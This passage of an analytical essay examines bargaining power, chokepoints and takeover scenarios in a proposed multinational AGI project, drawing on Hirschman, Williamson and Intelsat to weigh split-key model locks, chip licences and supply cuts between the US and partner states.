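Automated research could weaken the researchers' bargaining power. Abecassis and colleagues expect that AI will speed up innovation across the technology as it approaches human ability. If foreigners do 40% of the human research at a site, expelling them would cut the host's output by 40% when people do all the research, but by only 4% when AI systems do 90% of it, until the host finds replacements. The expelled researchers would also lose more, because they would leave those AI systems behind and need a great deal of compute to replace them.

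This estimate treats every researcher's work as equally replaceable. If a few people choose the experiments and judge the results, losing them could slow everything down, no matter how much of the routine work AI does. Members would also still want their own staff on site to check which experiments the AI systems are running, and for whom.

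## What happens when one member turns against the others

In a serious quarrel, members would use several chokepoints at once. The US might close its data centres while the Netherlands held back lithography machines and Germany recalled its staff. Whether such threats would deter members from acting first depends on how much each side needs the other and how long each can wait.

### Unequal dependence

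The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. By the late 1930s Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany, so Germany could win concessions by hinting that it might buy elsewhere. Germany often paid above world prices, though Hirschman denied that it needed to. A host that offered its partners very cheap access to a model might have similar influence, because they would have little reason to maintain an alternative.

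Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up resources and reliable suppliers. An article on interest.co.nz cites stockpiles of rare earths and efforts to make chips domestically as current examples.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Keohane and Nye distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it can adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains afterwards. In their example, two countries import the same share of their oil, so a price rise hurts both equally at first. If only one can switch to domestic fuel at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Likewise, any member cut off from the project's model will suffer on the first day, but one with its own copy will recover.

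In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman looked back critically at his earlier work. He argued that the weaker country usually pays far more attention to the relationship than the stronger one does, and so tries harder to escape it.

Legal control of a hub may not be enough to protect members that depend more on a partner than it depends on them. When the US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it reimposed sanctions that reached foreign firms with no presence in America, as Farrell and Newman recount. France's finance minister objected, and EU law forbade European companies to comply. SWIFT, the bank messaging network, is a Belgian company, yet it suspended several Iranian banks that November. The banks that own SWIFT had much more to lose in the US than in Iran.

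### Hostages that support a promise

Partners can make their promises more believable by giving each other something to lose. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared this to exchanging hostages, with the hostages being specialised investments that lose much of their value if the relationship ends. If the US spent billions on project chips that needed its partners' permission to run, those chips would be a hostage. Secretly building a duplicate site would be a preparation for leaving the project.

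Williamson advised choosing a hostage that matters to the giver but is of little use to the holder, who might otherwise keep it. By this test, data centres that the other members own on American soil are poor hostages, because the US could use them itself. A piece of a split key is a much better hostage, because it is useless without the other pieces.

The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. A threat to refuse a licence is easier to believe than a threat to destroy one's own chips, because a government can reverse a refusal. A cash bond in a neutral bank would compensate the injured members, but a state that expected to reach AGI first might choose to forfeit it.

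Timing affects the terms that members can get. A buyer can choose among several suppliers until it invests heavily in working with one, and then the two depend on each other. Williamson (1985) called this change the "fundamental transformation". The members can compare offers from several host states before construction, but moving the American sites once they are running would take years.

A powerful state might want its partners to be able to hurt it. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue in *Coordination, commitment and enforcement* that medieval rulers encouraged merchants' guilds for this reason. A guild could organise a boycott if a ruler cheated its members, so merchants could trust his promises and bring more trade. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which is evidence against the rival theory that they were cartels, since cartels should have reduced it. Foreign governments might similarly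 invest more in American data centres if they could punish the US for seizing them.

### When too many members can refuse

Giving everyone a veto can leave a valuable resource unused. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) uses Moscow's shops as its main example. In the early 1990s, many stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several organisations held rights over each shop, and any one of them could block its use.

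*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) models this formally. To use a car park, each driver must buy a separate ticket from every owner. Suppose the number of cars is 120 minus the total price in euros. A single owner earns most by charging €60. With two owners, if one charges €40, the other also does best at €40. The total price rises to €80 because each owner, in setting its own price, ignores the customers the other loses as a result.

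| Owners | Price of each ticket | Total price | Cars | Combined income | Compared with one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60 | €60 | 60 | €3,600 | 100% |
| 2 | €40 | €80 | 40 | €3,200 | 89% |
| 4 | €24 | €96 | 24 | €2,304 | 64% |
| 9 | €12 | €108 | 12 | €1,296 | 36% |

Together, n owners earn 4n/(n + 1)² of what a single owner would earn. Nine founders, each with a veto, might behave the same way if each demanded extra compute or a contract for its own industry before agreeing to anything.

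Buchanan and Yoon's model exaggerates the problem for a joint project, because they assume that the owners can't make a deal among themselves, and a treaty is such a deal. Requiring six founders' signatures instead of all nine also helps, because if one founder asks too much for its signature, the others can get another founder's instead.

### A takeover with the new model locked

Suppose the project has chips equivalent to 400,000 Nvidia H100s, half of them in the US, and runs an older model at all its sites. The members have just trained a new model, encrypted it and wiped every readable copy. Any six of Forethought's nine founders can unlock it. Each chip also needs a new licence every week, signed by any six founders. Chips that require such licences exist only as designs. The US government then takes over the sites on its territory, and the other eight founders object.

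Within the first hour, the US controls the buildings, the power, the staff on site and the logs of what members asked the older model there. It can also close the members' accounts. The other sites keep running, but they have to serve everyone with half the chips. The US has an encrypted copy of the new model but can't decrypt it.

By the end of the first week, the licences have run out and the 200,000 American chips have stopped. The other eight members can still license their own chips and unlock the new model, since any six of them are enough to do either. They start recalling the civil servants they lent to the project, while the US decides which foreign engineers may stay.

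Losing the chips would do little harm to the US. By the earlier extrapolation, it has the equivalent of about 3.1 million H100s, and at recent growth rates it adds another 200,000 in less than a month.

If the United States turned against the other founders, losing the model would hurt it much more than its other losses. The company that developed the model for the project would probably be American and would still have the methods, much of the code and experienced staff, but it might need a year to train a replacement. During that year, the other founders would have the better model but far less compute to run it on, so both sides would have good reason to negotiate.

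The US could also try to persuade five other founders to unlock the model with it. If its four Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agreed, it would need only one more signature, from Germany, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

By the third year, the supply of chips would matter most. By Abecassis and colleagues' estimates, the US has 75% of the world's AI compute, and everyone outside the US and China has about 10%. If the US got no new chips and this group doubled its compute every year, the group would overtake the US only near the end of the third year. It would probably take longer, because the US could retaliate by withholding chip designs and manufacturing equipment.

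### The same takeover with the model in use

Now suppose the founders unlocked the new model a month earlier, and American data centres are running it. Within the first hour, the US copies the readable weights to commercial machines. The project's American chips still stop within the week, but the model keeps running on the commercial machines, and the founders can no longer use their key pieces to restrain the US.

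Forethought's draft treaty calls for models that nobody can realistically make unsafe, and suggests training them not to be loyal to any one country or person. These safeguards would be valuable if they survived a takeover, but nobody has shown how to stop a well-equipped state from retraining a model whose weights it can read. The US could probably remove the safeguards this way.

After a year, both sides would have improved the model, but the US could draw on about 15 times as much compute as the project's surviving sites had at the start. Expelled researchers would have a copy of the model and some data centres, so they would be more useful to their home countries than the British atomic scientists were in 1947, but they would struggle to keep pace with the US.

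In the third year, a chip cut would hurt the US as much as in the locked case, but by then the US would have used the new model for three years instead of about two. If that model had helped it design a better successor or make chips with less foreign help, the cut might come too late.

### Fast and slow leverage

The leverage formula from the start makes the difference between the two cases clearer. Assume, with invented numbers, that:

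- closing the American sites costs the other members €200 million a month for 20 months;
- the US loses €1,000 million in its stake and idle equipment by closing them;
- being locked out of the new model costs the US €300 million a month for 12 months;
- stopping the American chips costs the US €250 million for a month, until it moves the work elsewhere;
- refusing the key costs the other members €200 million, and refusing licences costs them €100 million.

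| Leverage, in € million | Model locked | Model copied |
|---|---|---|
| US closes its sites | 4,000 − 4,600 = −600 | 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000 |
| Others refuse the key | 3,600 − 200 = 3,400 | 0 − 200 = −200 |
| Others refuse chip licences | 250 − 100 = 150 | 250 − 100 = 150 |

A takeover harms the US more than it harms its partners while the model is locked, but it harms the partners more once the US has a copy, even though the US has no more chips, votes or staff than before.

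A chip cut needs a separate calculation because its cost to the US grows each month. Suppose it costs the US €20 million in the first month, €40 million in the second, and €20 million more each month after that, while the supplying states lose €150 million in sales every month.

| Months after the cut | Total US loss (€ million) | Suppliers' total loss (€ million) | Difference (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
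| 3 | 120 | 450 | −330 |
| 12 | 1,560 | 1,800 | −240 |
| 14 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| 36 | 13,320 | 5,400 | 7,920 |

A threat to cut off chips would not cancel a host's threat to cut off access, because the chip cut would take effect much more slowly. For 14 months the suppliers would lose more than the US, and their own chip industries would press them to give in. A host that cuts off access does damage from the first evening, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did. If the other members needed two months to move all their work to their own sites, most of the harm to them would be over before the chip cut had hurt the US much.

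### Whether chip states can restrain the host

Under a six-of-nine rule, the four founders with essential chip industries can keep the model locked by themselves, but only if all four refuse to unlock it. All four rely on American military protection. If Washington offered one of them better terms, that state could give the approval needed to unlock the model.

Successful boycotts usually include a penalty for members that defect. When the Hanseatic towns, a league of mostly German trading cities, boycotted Bruges in 1358, they threatened to expel any member that kept trading. Bruges came to terms in 1360. The chip states could agree on a similar penalty in advance, such as cutting off a defector's access to the model, but their hold over a defector would be weaker than the US's.

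Some of the other threats Forethought lists might work faster. Partners could close their markets to American AI products, which would reduce the developers' income within months. They could also threaten to supply China instead, or even to attack data centres, though an attack would risk war with a nuclear power. Closing markets seems the most credible threat, although a US government that had just seized the project for strategic reasons might care little about lost sales.

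A threat that takes effect slowly can still deter a government that plans ahead. If American leaders expected a contest lasting five years, the prospect of losing ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips should worry them from the start. The threat would also help against gradual mistreatment, such as longer waiting times or smaller quotas, because the suppliers would have time to respond. The chip states could discourage a host from bullying its partners over several years, but they probably couldn't stop one that thought it needed only a few months.

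### If AI speeds up research

The most serious objection is that AI might improve too fast for a chip cut to matter. Forethought considers a scenario in which American leaders think AI algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If US compute would otherwise double every year, three years without new chips would leave the country with an eighth of the compute it would have had. Even a tenfold gain in software efficiency would more than make up for that.

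The other founders could also benefit from faster research, since they could unlock the same model. But AIs doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas, so the side with 15 times the compute should make more discoveries, and it could keep them secret.

Forethought's author now gives more weight to the possibility that an explosion in AI research based on software alone would be fairly mild, in which case cutting off the chip supply would still be largely effective. The author also thinks American leaders probably won't expect an explosion, but that governments are more likely to create a joint project if they expect one. A joint project is therefore most likely to exist when its members believe they have little time, which is also when a takeover would be most tempting and cutting off chips would be least useful.

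### The case for and against sharing control

Weaker members have the most to gain from shared control. Without it, they could pay for half the project and then quickly be shut out. Forethought also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than any one of them, because each will demand checks on the others and few of their leaders want to be dictators. That lower risk should matter to Americans too, since a future president who seized the project might use it against them.

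Critics worry first about delay. Abecassis and colleagues say that slow consensus has hampered some earlier multinational projects, and they want appointed managers to run the project they propose under the members' oversight. Members could avoid much of the delay by voting only on rare decisions, such as unlocking a new model, but they would still need a quick way to stop a dangerous one. Forethought believes that even a few months' pause during rapid progress could be hugely valuable. An off switch that several members can use makes a pause easier to start, but it also makes work harder to resume if some of them want to stay paused.

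Security is a harder problem, because the risk of theft rises with the number of sites that run the model. Sharing the keys adds little risk by itself, but the members who benefit most from shared control also want the model to run in their own territory.

The US might refuse to give its partners a veto over American data centres. Abecassis and colleagues cautiously project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028. If partners paid 48% of that, the US would save about $9.9 billion. American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the saving is too small to persuade the US to accept a veto. Partners would have to offer something scarcer, such as guaranteed chips, researchers, or a promise not to build a rival.

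Intelsat, the satellite consortium that inspired Forethought's design, is a mildly encouraging precedent. The American member began with about 61% of the votes in 1964. Other countries pressed for a more equal arrangement, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share at 40%. Forethought likewise proposes an interim treaty, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045. But the US still had plenty of its own satellites after giving up its majority. It would find it much harder to give up control of an AI system that it thought could determine its future.

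### A project with or without the United States

The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would exclude the US but run on American chips. The US would therefore have leverage over a joint project whether or not it was a member, but would use that leverage differently in each case.

| | US as a member and host | US outside, selling the chips |
|---|---|---|
| What it can stop within hours | Half the compute, and the members' accounts there | Little, unless American companies run the sites |
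| What it can stop over years | The supply of new chips | The supply of new chips |
| Whether it can take the project's model | Yes, if readable weights are on its soil | Only by theft |
| What it gives up in a quarrel | Its stake, its partners' money and some of their staff | Chip sales |
| What it still has afterwards | Its commercial compute, and perhaps the joint model | All its compute and its own models |

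After a quarrel with the US, the other members might have about the same number of chips whether or not the US had joined the project. In the takeover scenario, the eight other founders are left with 200,000. The rest of the G7 has an estimated 230,000 in total, and a project without the US could keep running any of those it had pooled, even if the US stopped selling new ones. A project with the US would probably have trained a stronger model by then, which the eight could unlock, but they would also face a rival that knew their methods and might have the same model.

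Leaving the US out protects members against a sudden loss, but it means a weaker model from the start. The US would also have less reason to hold back, because it would have no investment in the project's success. Abecassis and colleagues suggest in a note that members could reduce the danger by buying chips early and paying for alternatives to American designs.

The two plans could also happen in sequence. Forethought mentions that partners could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the US insisted on going alone, and a working project without the US would make that threat more credible. It would also give its members a fallback if a later joint project failed. They would need to move much faster than the original Airbus, which began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.
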